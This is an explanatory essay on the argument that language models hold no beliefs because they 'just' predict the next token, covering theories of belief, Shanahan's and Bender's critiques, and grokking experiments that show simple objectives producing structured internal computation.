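# The "just next-token prediction" argument against language model beliefs

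## What is next-token prediction, and what would count as a belief?

A large language model is a neural network, in effect a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, that takes in text and produces text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Engineers train them mainly by having them repeatedly predict how existing text continues. Some critics conclude that a language model believes nothing, because whatever it writes about geography or medicine, it is "just" predicting the next word. Whether that follows depends on what the predicting consists of and on what a belief is, a question philosophers were disputing long before language models existed.

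### From a prompt to a probability

Before a model processes a text, software splits the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) uses the prompt "New Orleans is in" and, for simplicity, treats each word as one token. The model turns each of the four tokens into a long list of numbers called an embedding. At first, the list for "in" carries information only about that word. The lists then pass through many layers. In each layer, a step called attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, so the list for "in" comes to reflect that "New" and "Orleans" precede it. A small network then reworks each list separately. After the last layer, the model computes its prediction from the final token's list alone, so any information in the prompt that affects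 the prediction must have reached that list by then.

What comes out is a probability for every token in the vocabulary. In symbols, the model computes

P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁),

the probability of each possible next token given all the tokens so far. A good model gives "Louisiana" a high probability here and gives "banana" and "aardvark" very low ones. To write running text, a program picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the end of the prompt and runs the model again on the longer text. A reply of two hundred tokens takes two hundred rounds of this.

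A new model's predictions are worthless, because nobody has yet tuned the adjustable numbers, known as weights. Pre-training does the tuning. Engineers feed the model the opening of an existing passage, a Wikipedia article for instance, and compare its probabilities with the token that actually came next. The loss measures how badly it did:

loss = −ln P(the token that actually came next),

where ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose the passage reads "New Orleans is in Louisiana". A model that gave "Louisiana" a probability of 0.5 incurs a loss of 0.69. At a probability of 0.9 the loss is 0.11, and at 0.01 it is 4.61, so a model pays heavily for having treated the actual continuation as nearly impossible. An algorithm called gradient descent then works out, for every weight, whether a slight increase or a slight decrease would have lowered the loss, and shifts the weight a little in that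 direction. It repeats this across a body of text that often runs to trillions of words, according to Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*. The result is a base model, which is good at continuing text plausibly and poor at following instructions.

The loss depends only on the text and the model's probabilities, not on whether the text is true. Suppose that 70 of every 100 passages that open with "New Orleans is in" continue with "Louisiana" and the other 30 continue with "trouble". A model that assigns these continuations probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 has an average loss of 0.61. If it instead assigns 0.9 to "Louisiana" and 0.1 to "trouble", its average loss rises to 0.76, even though New Orleans is in Louisiana. The average loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each continuation appears in text like this.

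Post-training adjusts the base model, using example answers, human ratings of its replies or rewards based on automatic checks, until it can hold a conversation and carry out instructions. The chatbots most people use have gone through both stages.

### What a belief is

In ordinary English, "I believe" often signals faith or doubt, but philosophers use the word more broadly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) defines believing something as, roughly, taking it to be the case. Most examples are ordinary, such as believing that one has a head or that there is a coffee mug on the desk. What one believes is a proposition, which is what a sentence expresses. "Snow is white" and the German "Schnee ist weiss" express the same proposition, so the belief that snow is white is not tied to any particular string of words.

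A person can also hold a belief without thinking about it. Someone who learned at school that Burundi is south of Rwanda still believes it while asleep. Philosophers call this a standing belief, and call a belief occurrent when the person is thinking of it. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that if language models have beliefs, the weights, which stay fixed once training ends, would store the standing ones. Occurrent beliefs would appear in the activations, the numbers that the layers compute afresh for each prompt.

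Beliefs can also come in degrees, called credences, which run from 0 (certainty that a proposition is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). The New Orleans example shows that a model's output probabilities can't simply be read as its credences. A probability of 0.7 on "Louisiana" does not mean the model is 70 per cent confident that the city is there, because the remaining 0.3 went to "trouble", which is not another possible location. Keeling and Street, whose work Millière and Buckner summarise, regard inferring a credence in a proposition from the probability of a token as an intractable problem.

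Philosophers usually distinguish belief from hoping, doubting or imagining by the role it plays. Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025), in *Belief*, divide this role into what typically produces a belief (mostly evidence), how it interacts with other mental states, and which actions it leads to. For example, a woman walks to the fridge because she wants a beer and believes there is one inside. If she stopped believing this, she would stay in her chair and stop counting on the beer in her plans for the evening. Most philosophers accept a role of roughly this kind, but they disagree about what, if anything in particular, a thing must have inside it to fill the role. That disagreement bears directly on whether language models can have beliefs.

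Jerry Fodor's answer was that believing requires an internal representation. On his view the mind contains something like sentences in a "language of thought", and a person believes that Burundi is south of Rwanda when an internal sentence with that content plays the right causal part in their thinking. Having the sentence somewhere in the head is not sufficient, because a person who merely imagines Burundi south of Rwanda has it too. The representation must be available as a premise in reasoning and as a guide in working out how to get what one wants. Fodor also expected such representations to have parts that recombine, so that whoever can think that Burundi is south of Rwanda can normally think that Rwanda is south of Burundi. (Other representationalists point out that maps recombine in the same way, and that beliefs might be more like maps than sentences.)

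For a language model to believe that Burundi lies south of Rwanda, Fodor's account would require it to have an internal state with that content, and that state would have to cause the model's relevant answers. The same state would be used to answer which border a driver heading south from Kigali, the Rwandan capital, will reach and which of the two countries is nearer the North Pole. If researchers altered the state so that it placed Burundi north of Rwanda, both answers should change.

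Dispositionalists think that to believe something is to be disposed to act, speak and react as though it were true. Inner workings matter only so far as they produce that pattern. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Rudolfo, an alien who settles in the United States and becomes a tax lawyer and football fan. It seems natural to say that Rudolfo believes a field goal is worth three points, even if nobody knows what goes on in his head. Eric Schwitzgebel, a dispositionalist philosopher, compares belief to a personality trait such as extraversion. Nobody expects to find one inner state that makes a person extraverted.

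A dispositionalist would therefore ask the model many questions about Burundi without examining its internals. They would test whether it agrees that Burundi is south of Rwanda however the question is worded, rejects the reverse, corrects a traveller whose plan has the two countries the wrong way round, and draws consequences that nobody spelled out. A well-known difficulty is that the behaviour that goes with one belief also depends on other beliefs and on desires. For example, a person who believes that it will rain takes an umbrella only if they also think that umbrellas work and want to stay dry. Similarly, a model playing a schoolboy who is bad at geography will put Burundi in the wrong place, and whether this counts against the belief depends on what else is true of the model at that moment.

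Daniel Dennett's method, the intentional stance, relies on that dependence. It involves treating a system as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want given its situation and purposes, and predicting that it will do whatever would satisfy those wants if those beliefs were true. On Dennett's view, if this method gives the best available predictions of the system's behavior, the system has those beliefs and desires, and there is no further fact to discover. Goldstein and Levinstein call this family of views interpretationism and stress that, on such views, beliefs and desires must be attributed together, so one cannot credit a system with the belief about Burundi and leave open whether it has any goals.

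So Dennett's account needs a case where the model is trying to get something done. For example, a model that plans road trips might have a customer in Kigali who wants the shortest drive into Burundi. An observer who assumes that the model aims to serve the customer and believes that Burundi lies to the south can predict that it will pick a southern border crossing and reject a route through Uganda, to the north. If such predictions keep proving correct across many different requests, then on this account the model has the belief. If small changes in wording alter its plans so much that no stable set of goals and beliefs predicts them, the model lacks the belief, even if its internal map is accurate.

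A single correct completion is not enough for belief on any of these accounts. A model that is given "The country directly south of Rwanda is" and puts a high probability on "Burundi" has done one thing that a believer would do, but a trained parrot could do the same. The accounts differ on stranger cases, such as a machine imagined by the philosopher Ned Block that holds an intelligent conversation by looking up each remark in a database of all possible exchanges. The machine lacks the inner structure that Fodor required, but anyone who counts only outward verbal behaviour will struggle to explain why it is not a believer.

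### Four conditions for a belief-like representation

Economists and decision theorists infer people's beliefs from their choices. If you offer someone either a dollar if P is true or a dollar if Q is true, their choice shows which they think is more likely. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that this method is of little help with a language model, which cannot receive the dollar and may have no use for it. Unlike with people, though, researchers can read every number inside a model and change any of them. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore propose looking for an internal representation of truth, some way in which the model marks sentences as true or false and then uses the mark in working out what to write. Researchers usually look for one with a probe, a small separate model trained to read a given piece of information from the larger model's internal activity. Herrmann and Levinstein set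 out four conditions for calling a candidate representation belief-like.

The first condition is accuracy. The probe's readings should mostly be correct on settled questions that the training text covered well. For example, it should label "Burundi is south of Rwanda" true and "Rwanda is south of Burundi" false. Nobody can run this check on a disputed question, such as whether Keynesian economics is broadly correct. Accuracy is required because beliefs are worth attributing to a model only if true ones help explain why it performs so well. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring only that beliefs be reasonable given what the model had read, but decided that reasonableness is much harder to test. Accuracy alone proves little, however, because on a list of well-known facts, the true sentences are also the ones that are easy to verify online, and a probe could be picking up either property.

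Coherence requires the readings to fit together. If "Paris is in France" reads as true, "Paris is not in France" should read as false, and "the cup is to the right of the dog" should read the same as "the dog is to the left of the cup". The method must also work on compounds such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author". Researchers can test coherence without knowing the facts. For example, they don't need to know how many stars are in the Milky Way to check whether a set of beliefs reflects that the number is either even or odd. But a consistent fiction is also coherent, so coherence is not sufficient on its own either.

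Uniformity means that one way of reading the representation works across subjects. A probe that identifies true statements about the locations of cities should also identify true statements about the relative sizes of numbers. Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge that this is the most practical of the four criteria. A model that tracked truth differently for each subject might still have beliefs in some sense, but researchers would have no single representation to read.

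The last condition, use, is that the model relies on the representation when it produces text. Herrmann and Levinstein illustrate it with an imagined test. A model reads that it is raining, that "you" do not want to get wet, and that the choices are an umbrella, a newspaper and an apple. It recommends the umbrella. Researchers then shift its internal state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false, and it recommends the newspaper instead. That would be evidence that the state had been guiding the answer. Real cases are harder to interpret because what a model writes depends on more than its beliefs. For example, true beliefs help both an honest system and a deceitful one, even though the two write very different things.

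These standards are proposals that philosophers have not agreed on. They suit representationalists best; a dispositionalist could reject uniformity outright because it concerns internal mechanisms. Herrmann and Levinstein treat the conditions as matters of degree and set no threshold. People's beliefs are not perfectly coherent either, and the better a representation meets all four conditions, the more useful it is to think of it as belief-like. People also expect a friend's beliefs to last from one day to the next, but Herrmann and Levinstein hold off on requiring stability over time until researchers have better ways of comparing a model's internal states across time. They also set no condition on origins, so a representation could meet all four whatever training objective had shaped it. Philosophers who think that a belief must come from a process that selects for truth would want to add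 a fifth condition.

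## How does the argument from next-token prediction run, and who makes it?

Murray Shanahan's *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) makes the critics' case most carefully. Shanahan, an AI researcher at Imperial College London, worried that models had become so good at producing human-like text that people were applying words like "believes" and "knows" to them without asking whether the words still fit. He suggests that we keep reminding ourselves what a language model actually does when it answers a question.

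### Three prompts, and Bob and BOT

Suppose a user gives a base model the prompt "The first person to walk on the Moon was" and the model continues with "Neil Armstrong". According to Shanahan, the user has in an important sense asked which words are most likely to come next, given how words are distributed across the vast body of public English text, rather than asked about the history of space travel. "Neil Armstrong" is a good answer to either question. Shanahan says the same of "After the ring was destroyed, Frodo Baggins returned to", which the model completes with "the Shire", and of "Twinkle twinkle", which it completes with "little star".

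For a human reader, these answers relate to truth in different ways. Armstrong was a real man who walked on the real Moon, Frodo returned to the Shire only within Tolkien's novels, and "little star" is correct only because those are the words of the rhyme. The model performs the same operation each time, and Shanahan holds that the differences are invisible at that level. They matter a great deal to users, who need to know whether an answer describes the real world, but on his view people draw the distinction, not the model.

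The Burundi example used earlier is also Shanahan's. Alice asks Bob, whom she has known for years, which country is south of Rwanda, and he says he thinks it's Burundi. Bob is often wrong about such things, so she also asks BOT, an imaginary question-answering system built on a language model, and gets the same answer. Alice could reasonably remark that both Bob and BOT knew the answer.

Bob, though, understands that a person is asking and that his reply will affect what she believes, and he wants to tell her something she doesn't know. Shanahan calls this a communicative intent. Bob can also check whether he is right by looking for himself, consulting Wikipedia or a book, asking someone knowledgeable, thinking it through or arguing it out with friends.

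BOT, by contrast, answers Alice by continuing a script. Its designers put a hidden passage before whatever she types, because a question followed directly by its answer is not especially likely text, but play and film scripts are common. The passage introduces a conversation between a user and a clever, knowledgeable AI agent, and gives a couple of sample exchanges, such as one about where Einstein was born. Alice's question goes at the end, followed by BOT's name, and the model continues from there. Shanahan concludes that BOT has no communicative intent and does not know that anyone is there.

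Shanahan treats whether BOT has beliefs as a separate question and starts with the base model inside it. The base model doesn't "really" know anything, he writes, because "all it does, at a fundamental level, is sequence prediction". Some of the sequences express propositions, but they are special only to the people who wrote the training text or who read the output. Shanahan is willing to allow that the model knows which words tend to follow which. But he calls it a category mistake to confuse knowing that "Burundi" is likely to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is" with knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda. For example, a person can know that "little" follows "Twinkle, twinkle", but it makes no sense to say that anyone knows that twinkle twinkle little.

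The rhyme shows that knowing what word comes next is different from knowing a fact. But a geography teacher has both kinds of knowledge, and the rhyme does not show that a model can't. To show that, Shanahan needs his further claim that sequence prediction is all a base model does.

Shanahan considers the objection that training might have produced internal mechanisms that deserve the name "knowledge" or "belief", because having them makes predictions more accurate. He grants that large models acquire surprising abilities, but answers that the mechanisms, whatever they are, "cannot in themselves be sensitive to the truth or otherwise" of the sequences the model predicts. A base model has no access to the world its words are about, and it cannot check those words against what other speakers agree on. It can store knowledge, including everyday knowledge that no encyclopedia records, but only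 in the way an encyclopedia does, and saying that Wikipedia "knows" where Burundi is would be a figure of speech.

This is the boldest claim in Shanahan's argument. He infers it from what a base model has access to, without examining the model's internals to test it.

### Where Shanahan stops

The conclusion is narrower than many people who repeat the argument suppose. Its strictest part concerns base models. Shanahan says it at least makes sense to ask whether BOT as a whole has beliefs. For a system this simple, he thinks the answer is "surely still 'no'", because BOT can't use the words "true" and "false" in all the ways that people do. He extends the point to post-training, which he says only skews the distribution of words the model has learned.

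Shanahan is more hesitant in his verdict on more elaborate systems. He finds talk of belief more compelling for a system that regularly consults a trustworthy website and corrects itself, as long as it refers to the whole system. He also notes that a model trained on images paired with text may write "This is a picture of a dog" because of a kennel in the background, since dogs and kennels tend to appear together. But he imagines an improved version that forms a hypothesis about a picture, checks it (perhaps by asking a person) and is trained further to stop it repeating statements that turned out false. Talk of belief would "perhaps be less problematic" in that case.

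He is still cautious about SayCan, a robot whose language model proposes steps, such as finding a sponge to clean up a spill. A separate module uses the robot's sensors to judge which steps are possible. SayCan can act in the world, but its language model learned only from text, not from talking to people while doing things with them.

Shanahan also denies that he is showing belief to be impossible in principle for systems built on language models, and he defends no particular theory of belief. When he asks whether a system "really" has beliefs, he means whether people would still want to use the word once they knew more about how the system works. He doesn't object when people say that their phone thinks they're in the car park, since everyone understands this as shorthand. He describes this way of talking as taking Dennett's intentional stance. But Dennett thought that predictive success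 settles whether a system has beliefs, so he could not have dismissed a very successful case as just a figure of speech.

### Form without meaning

A related argument, better known to the public, concerns understanding. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru, et al., 2021) starts from the idea that a language pairs forms, such as written words, with meanings. Training text contains only the forms, so the paper concludes that language models have no access to meaning, however well they perform.

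Bender and Gebru argue that the output reads well because of how people interpret language. People who talk to each other share background knowledge, know that they share it, and keep track of what the other person thinks. When they read something by a stranger, they likewise build a rough picture of the author and what the author was trying to convey, and they still do this when a machine produced the text. Bender and Gebru give the example of GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, which responded to a prompt about the Russian mercenary company Wagner with a fluent, detailed life of its leader. They call such text only "seemingly" coherent. In their account, the model strings forms together according to how likely they are to combine, "but without any reference to meaning: a stochastic parrot" ("stochastic" means involving chance).

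Bender and Gebru were not writing specifically about belief, and Shanahan deliberately takes no position on meaning. But Bender and Gebru also deny that a language model's text is based on "any model of the world". If they are right, a representationalist such as Fodor would have to conclude that the system has no beliefs about the world. They also cite tests in which researchers removed superficial cues from the questions to show what language models of the time had been relying on. A better model could get different results on those tests, but the argument from form would still apply to it, since a model trained on text has been given only form.

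That helps explain why Bender makes much the same argument five years later, about much more capable systems. In *The AI Con* (2025), a book against AI hype, she and the sociologist Alex Hanna call language models "synthetic text extruding machines", a phrase quoted in the essay *They Are Brilliant Plagiarists*. A review in The India Forum (2025) uses the word "cat" to explain her reasoning. A model can learn the word's grammar and that it often appears near "furry". For a person, the word also refers to an animal with a certain kind of body and may carry emotional associations. Bender holds that no amount of text will give a model that reference or those associations.

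Bender's lecture *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of "AI"* (2026) recalls a thought experiment that she devised with the computational linguist Alexander Koller. They imagined an intelligent octopus with access only to the form of a language, and argued that it would learn only patterns in that form. Because they assumed an intelligent learner from the start, making a model more intelligent would not answer their argument. Bender also rejects comparisons between models and small children, because children learn to speak through rich social interaction.

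In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an encyclopedia article, Bender compares today's chatbots with ELIZA, a program that Joseph Weizenbaum published in 1966. ELIZA followed simple rules, turning "You hate me" into "What makes you think I hate you?", but Weizenbaum's secretary still asked him to leave the room while she used it. Modern models draw on vast amounts of text instead of handwritten rules, but Bender maintains that they too only manipulate linguistic form, while their users imagine "a mind that isn't there". When developers claim that a model can reason, she argues instead that it repeatedly outputs likely next words and the people testing it interpret the result as reasoning.

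### Four arguments in one slogan

People who say "It's just a next-token predictor" may be talking about how engineers trained a model or about what the model does when it runs. They may also use the remark to support either of two conclusions. In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) use these distinctions to classify what they call etiological debunking arguments. Someone making such an argument cites the cause of a behaviour as a reason to consider it poor evidence of a mind.

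Some of these arguments aim to show that a mental state is superfluous, because something else already explains the behaviour. Others aim to exclude the mental state altogether, on the ground that a system with this history or these workings could not have it. Grzankowski and colleagues, who are critics of all four kinds, give an example of each:

| | The mental state is superfluous | The mental state is excluded |
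|---|---|---|
| **Because of how engineers trained the model** | Consciousness: the training text includes many descriptions of experiences, which fully explains why the model produces them | Understanding: coherent text can come from training in word prediction or from life among speakers, and only life among speakers gives understanding |
| **Because of how the model works** | Belief: what look like assertions are fully explained as successful next-token predictions | Pain: the model's outputs come from multiplying grids of numbers, and only something with a body can feel pain |

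Belief appears in only one cell of their table, but critics have also argued against language model beliefs in other ways. The slogan can be spelled out as at least four arguments, each of which depends on a premise that its defenders tend to leave unstated.

### Version 1: the objective is too simple

1. Pre-training pushes a model towards one thing, accurate prediction of the next token.
2. Predicting the next token is a simple objective.
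3. Training on a simple objective produces only mechanisms that are too simple for belief.
4. So a pre-trained language model has no beliefs.

People rarely spell out premise 3, but without it the first two imply nothing about what is inside the trained model. It belongs in the table's top right cell because it rules out belief on the basis of training.

Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025), in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, describe a broader form of this argument, aimed at cognition in general, as perhaps the most common kind of "Justaism". They take this mocking name for dismissing a model as "just" something from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. They keep a webpage of examples from research papers and public debate, including descriptions of models as statistical auto-complete. But Hussain and colleagues oppose the argument, and they explicitly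 exempt Bender and Koller's argument about form and meaning from the charge. Shanahan doesn't depend on premise 3 either, since he allows that training for prediction may produce unexpected abilities. This version is easier to find in slogans than in a worked-out defence.

### Version 2: prediction already explains the behaviour

1. Next-token prediction fully explains everything a language model writes, including sentences that look like statements of belief.
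2. This explanation competes with an explanation in terms of beliefs, and is the better of the two.
3. If a better, competing explanation fully accounts for some behaviour, that behaviour is no evidence of belief.
4. So nothing a language model writes is evidence that it has beliefs.

This is the argument in the table's belief cell. *They Are Brilliant Plagiarists* expresses something like premise 1 when it describes ChatGPT as "still just generating strings of words and phrases probabilistically". Bender's rival explanation of apparent reasoning has the same structure, with reasoning in place of belief.

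The argument depends mainly on premise 2, which Grzankowski and colleagues split into two requirements. First, the explanations must compete, meaning that anyone who accepts one has to reject the other. An investigator who suspects that someone burned down a house with petrol will drop the suspicion if she learns that lightning started the fire. If she instead learns the chemistry of burning petrol, she has a fuller explanation of the fire and no reason to drop the suspicion. A defender of version 2 has to show that next-token prediction competes with beliefs as an explanation, as lightning does with petrol. Second, the next-token explanation must be better. Critics usually argue that it is simpler because it doesn't posit beliefs, but simplicity settles the matter only if the two explanations are otherwise equally good.

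Even with premise 2, the conclusion is only that language models' output gives no reason to think they have beliefs. A critic who wants to conclude that they have no beliefs has to add that there is no other evidence, for instance from inside the models, and that one should deny beliefs wherever evidence for them is missing.

### Version 3: the history is wrong

1. People come to have beliefs by dealing with the world and with other people in it.
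2. A language model's training consisted of predicting text.
3. Nothing has beliefs unless it has a history like the one people have.
4. So a language model has no beliefs.

Version 3, like version 1, rules out belief because of how models are trained, but for a different reason. Its defenders can accept that training on prediction built the right mechanisms, which defenders of version 1 think it could not have done, and still hold that mechanisms with that origin don't count. Grzankowski and colleagues compare this kind of argument with an example from the philosopher Hilary Putnam, in which an ant crawling over sand happens to trace a line that looks like Winston Churchill. The ant has never seen Churchill and did not intend to draw him, so Putnam denies that the line in itself represents him, however close the likeness.

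Bender and Gebru come closest to this reasoning. They say that a language model's text can't be based on communicative intent or a model of the world, because the training data "never included sharing thoughts with a listener". Their claim is about intent and understanding, so using it to argue against belief requires a further step. Shanahan stresses that people share an evolutionary heritage and learn language together, but he also writes that what the finished model is like matters more than how it was produced, which is hard to reconcile with premise 3.

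The third premise is again the unstated one. It is a claim about what belief is, and nobody could establish it by studying language models. Its defenders also have to say which part of human history is essential to belief (conversation, perception, evolution or something else) before anyone can check whether a model's training lacked it.

### Version 4: text alone cannot separate true from false

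1. Nothing has beliefs about the world unless it can tell true statements from false ones.
2. A language model takes in only text, and has no other access to what the text is about.
3. Nothing can tell true statements from false ones on the basis of text alone.
4. So a language model has no beliefs about the world.

This is Shanahan's main argument. It rules out belief, and it draws on both rows of the table, since a base model receives only text, both during training and when it runs. He states the first two premises outright. He needs the third to get from a model's lack of access to the world to his claim that no mechanism inside it could be sensitive to truth. Someone who has spent her whole life in a library can't check the books against the world, but that doesn't settle whether she could work out which of them to trust.

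Shanahan might reply that he never needed premise 3, because by telling true from false he means actively checking and revising beliefs. Bob can go and look, ask around, and change his mind when the evidence goes against him. Shanahan says that nothing counts as a belief about the shared world, in the fullest sense, without a background ability to revise beliefs in this way. On that reading, a base model fails almost by definition, since it can't go and look at anything. But premise 1 then requires the ability to investigate, which is much more demanding than having an internal state that varies with the truth, roughly what Herrmann and Levinstein's accuracy condition requires. Shanahan declines to defend any particular account of belief, and he does not argue that every good account would require this ability.

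## Does a training objective reveal how a model works inside?

The remark that a base model predicts the next token can mean three different things, and only two of them are easy to check.

"Next-token prediction" can describe what training rewarded, which was giving a high probability to the token that actually came next. That description is true of any base model, and anyone with access to the training code can confirm it.

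"Next-token prediction" can also describe the form of a model's output, a list of probabilities for possible next tokens. That description is accurate too, but it would fit anything that answered in this format. A geography teacher who agreed to reply only with percentages for possible next words would produce the same kind of output, and she would still have her beliefs about Burundi.

"Next-token prediction" can also describe the computation between input and output, which turns "The country directly south of Rwanda is" into a high probability for "Burundi". Used this way, the phrase identifies the result but doesn't explain how the layers reach it. They might retrieve a memorized phrase, use something like a map, or do something that nobody has thought to look for. We can't tell which by reading the training code, because engineers choose only the loss and the general design of the network,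 and gradient descent finds the weights.

For a representationalist such as Fodor, whether a model has beliefs depends on the model's internal computation. Critics who say the model is "just" predicting the next token treat knowledge of its training and output as knowledge of that computation too.

### Inferring the means from the goal

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) argue that Shanahan makes this mistake, as do Bender and Gebru. Levinstein and Herrmann accept that a language model models which words are likely to follow which, but they reject Shanahan's conclusion that its internal mechanisms therefore cannot be sensitive to truth. Telling true statements from false ones might be a good way to predict what comes next, in which case a model could track truth for that purpose.

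Their example is an investor who cares only about profit. Suppose a share will earn her $100 if the firm does well and lose her $50 if it does badly. If she thinks the firm has a 70 per cent chance of doing well, her expected profit is 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 50 = $55, so she buys. If she thinks the chance is 30 per cent, the same calculation gives −$5, so she doesn't. Her goal is the same in both cases, but her decision depends on what she believes about the firm. The fact that she is "just" maximizing profit therefore doesn't show that she has no beliefs.

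Levinstein and Herrmann don't conclude that language models have beliefs. They point out that some situations put little pressure on an agent to form accurate beliefs, and that theorists have even modelled cases where an agent does better by not learning from its surroundings at all. They say it is "largely an empirical matter" whether next-token prediction favours beliefs.

Their reply works against the inference from goal to means, but it is weaker against Shanahan's argument from access. The usefulness of a capacity doesn't show that training can produce it. The investor would also profit from knowing next week's lottery numbers, but she has no way to learn them. If text alone can't separate true from false, a language model can't learn to track truth either, however useful that would be. Levinstein and Herrmann acknowledge that they haven't fully answered the worry that a language model's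 predictions involve no model of the world. A sceptic could grant that the system tracks something like truth and still deny that its internal states are about anything. Levinstein and Herrmann suggest studying the hidden quantities that a model uses to make its predictions, much as a person predicting coin tosses might use an estimate of the coin's bias.

### Two ways to add three-digit numbers

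The three-digit numbers, from 100 to 999, form 810,000 ordered pairs. Suppose engineers train two systems on 81,000 of these pairs, rewarding each for predicting what follows prompts like "274 + 358 =". One system stores the 81,000 answers in a table and looks them up. The other adds the units, then the tens, then the hundreds, carrying where necessary.

Both systems give the correct answer a probability of 1 on every training pair, so both have a loss of −ln 1 = 0. Because they also had the same objective, an observer can't tell from the objective or the loss which of them contains the table.

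The two systems differ on the remaining 729,000 pairs. The adding system gets all of them right. The other system has no table entries for them, so it can only guess. Even if it always answered 1,099, the most common sum, it would be right only about once in 900 tries.

Held-out sums wouldn't reveal a table that contained all 810,000 answers. A tester who suspected one would have to try four-digit numbers or look inside the system. Held-out sums also wouldn't show which method a successful system uses, since there is more than one way to add. Levinstein and Herrmann make this point about language models with an image from the philosopher W. V. Quine, comparing different models trained on the same language to bushes clipped into identical elephants, with the twigs arranged differently inside each one.

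### A network that switched from memorizing to computing

The two adding systems are imaginary, but researchers have watched a single network move from one kind of solution to the other. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers, the type of network used in language models, on modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a clock, where five hours after nine is two. In their best-known run, a network learned division modulo 97 from half of the possible equations. It received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input indicated that 5 comes after 4.

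The network got nearly all its training equations right in under 1,000 steps. On the held-out half, it improved very little until about 100,000 steps and needed close to a million to get nearly all of them right. Power and colleagues named this late improvement "grokking".

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what changed inside a one-layer transformer as it learned to add modulo 113. In this arithmetic the count returns to 0 after 112, so 100 + 20 = 7. They trained the model on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon answered all of these correctly but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training pairs, its accuracy on the rest rose to nearly 100 per cent.

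By the end, the network was adding by rotation. It represented each number *a* as an angle on a circle, using the values cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*), where *w* = 2π*k*/113 and *k* is a whole number that sets how far round the circle each step goes. It then combined the angles of the two inputs using a rule from school trigonometry:

cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*).

Finally, it scored every possible answer *c* by computing cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is the correct sum.

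One circle would not do this reliably. With *k* = 1, an answer wrong by one still scores 0.998. The network used five circles, with *k* equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and added their scores. If all five counted equally, the correct answer would score 5 and an answer wrong by one would score about −2.

To test this account, Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies the network relied on, and its performance fell to chance. Removing all the other frequencies improved it slightly. They also analyzed earlier stages of training and found that the rotation method developed gradually while accuracy on the held-out pairs was still poor. The sudden improvement came later, as training removed what the network had memorized.

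Throughout training, the objective rewarded the network for giving a high probability to the right symbol after the equals sign. "It just predicts the next token" was therefore true both when the network was memorizing and when it was adding, so no one could have used that description to tell which it was doing.

The outcome depended on more than the prediction score. Nanda and colleagues used weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step and so favours solutions that work with small weights. Without some pressure of this kind, their networks never grokked. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internals of AI systems, describes the usual explanation as a competition between a memorizing mechanism and a general one, which differ in how efficiently they use the weights. But Power and colleagues left explicit weight decay out of their best-known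 run, so it can't always be essential. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced grokking on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on arithmetic.

Power and colleagues also trained networks on the operation *x*³ + *xy*² + *y* modulo 97. These networks memorized the equations they were shown but failed to generalize within the training time allowed, even when they had seen 95 per cent of all the equations. Critics are therefore right to take seriously the possibility that an accurate predictor contains only memorized answers.

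These experiments undermine the claim that a simple objective can produce only simple mechanisms. Nobody programmed circles or trigonometry into the network, and its objective takes one line to write down. The experiments don't show that a large language model has beliefs, or even that it computes more than it memorizes. A network with one layer and one task is much simpler than a chatbot, so evidence about chatbots has to come from studying language models themselves.

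### Does "next-token prediction" compete with belief?

The argument that prediction makes beliefs superfluous works only if the two explanations compete and the one without beliefs is better. The first condition is hard to meet, as the adding network shows. "It memorized the answer" and "it worked out the answer by rotation" are rival explanations of how the network handles a particular sum, but "it predicted the next token" is compatible with both. Similarly, if a language model says that Burundi is south of Rwanda, a memorized phrase might compete with a belief as an explanation, but next-token prediction does not obviously compete with a belief.

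Grzankowski and colleagues compare this with the different levels at which people explain human behaviour. A woman reaches for a glass because she wants water, and also because certain nerves fired. Most people accept both explanations. A critic who thinks that an account of a model's workings rules out beliefs must either say the same about humans or explain why the two levels conflict only in language models. Some philosophers do hold that if events in the brain are sufficient to cause an action, the desire plays no part in causing it. But this argument applies equally to human beliefs, so it gives the critic no reason to treat language models differently.

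The argument faces a similar difficulty if it appeals to how a model was trained instead of how it works. Grzankowski and colleagues point out that next-token prediction on varied text is more a general description of many tasks than a single task. Continuing "2 + 2 =" is an arithmetic problem, and continuing "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" is a logic problem. A model may fail to learn logic from such examples, but we can't conclude that it failed just because it was trained to predict tokens.

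The second requirement is that the explanation without beliefs be better. Grzankowski and colleagues argue that it is simpler but much less informative, because it fits whatever a model writes. They illustrate this with the Sally-Anne test, in which Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, Anne moves it to a box, and the question is where Sally will look when she comes back. If a model correctly answers "in the basket" because it can keep track of what other people think, it should also succeed on quite different problems that need the same ability. Saying that it answered by predicting the next token doesn't help us predict how it will do on those problems, because the same would be true if it had answered "in the box". Physics has this problem as an explanation of human behaviour, because knowing that everything a person does is matter in motion doesn't help anyone predict what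 that person will do next.

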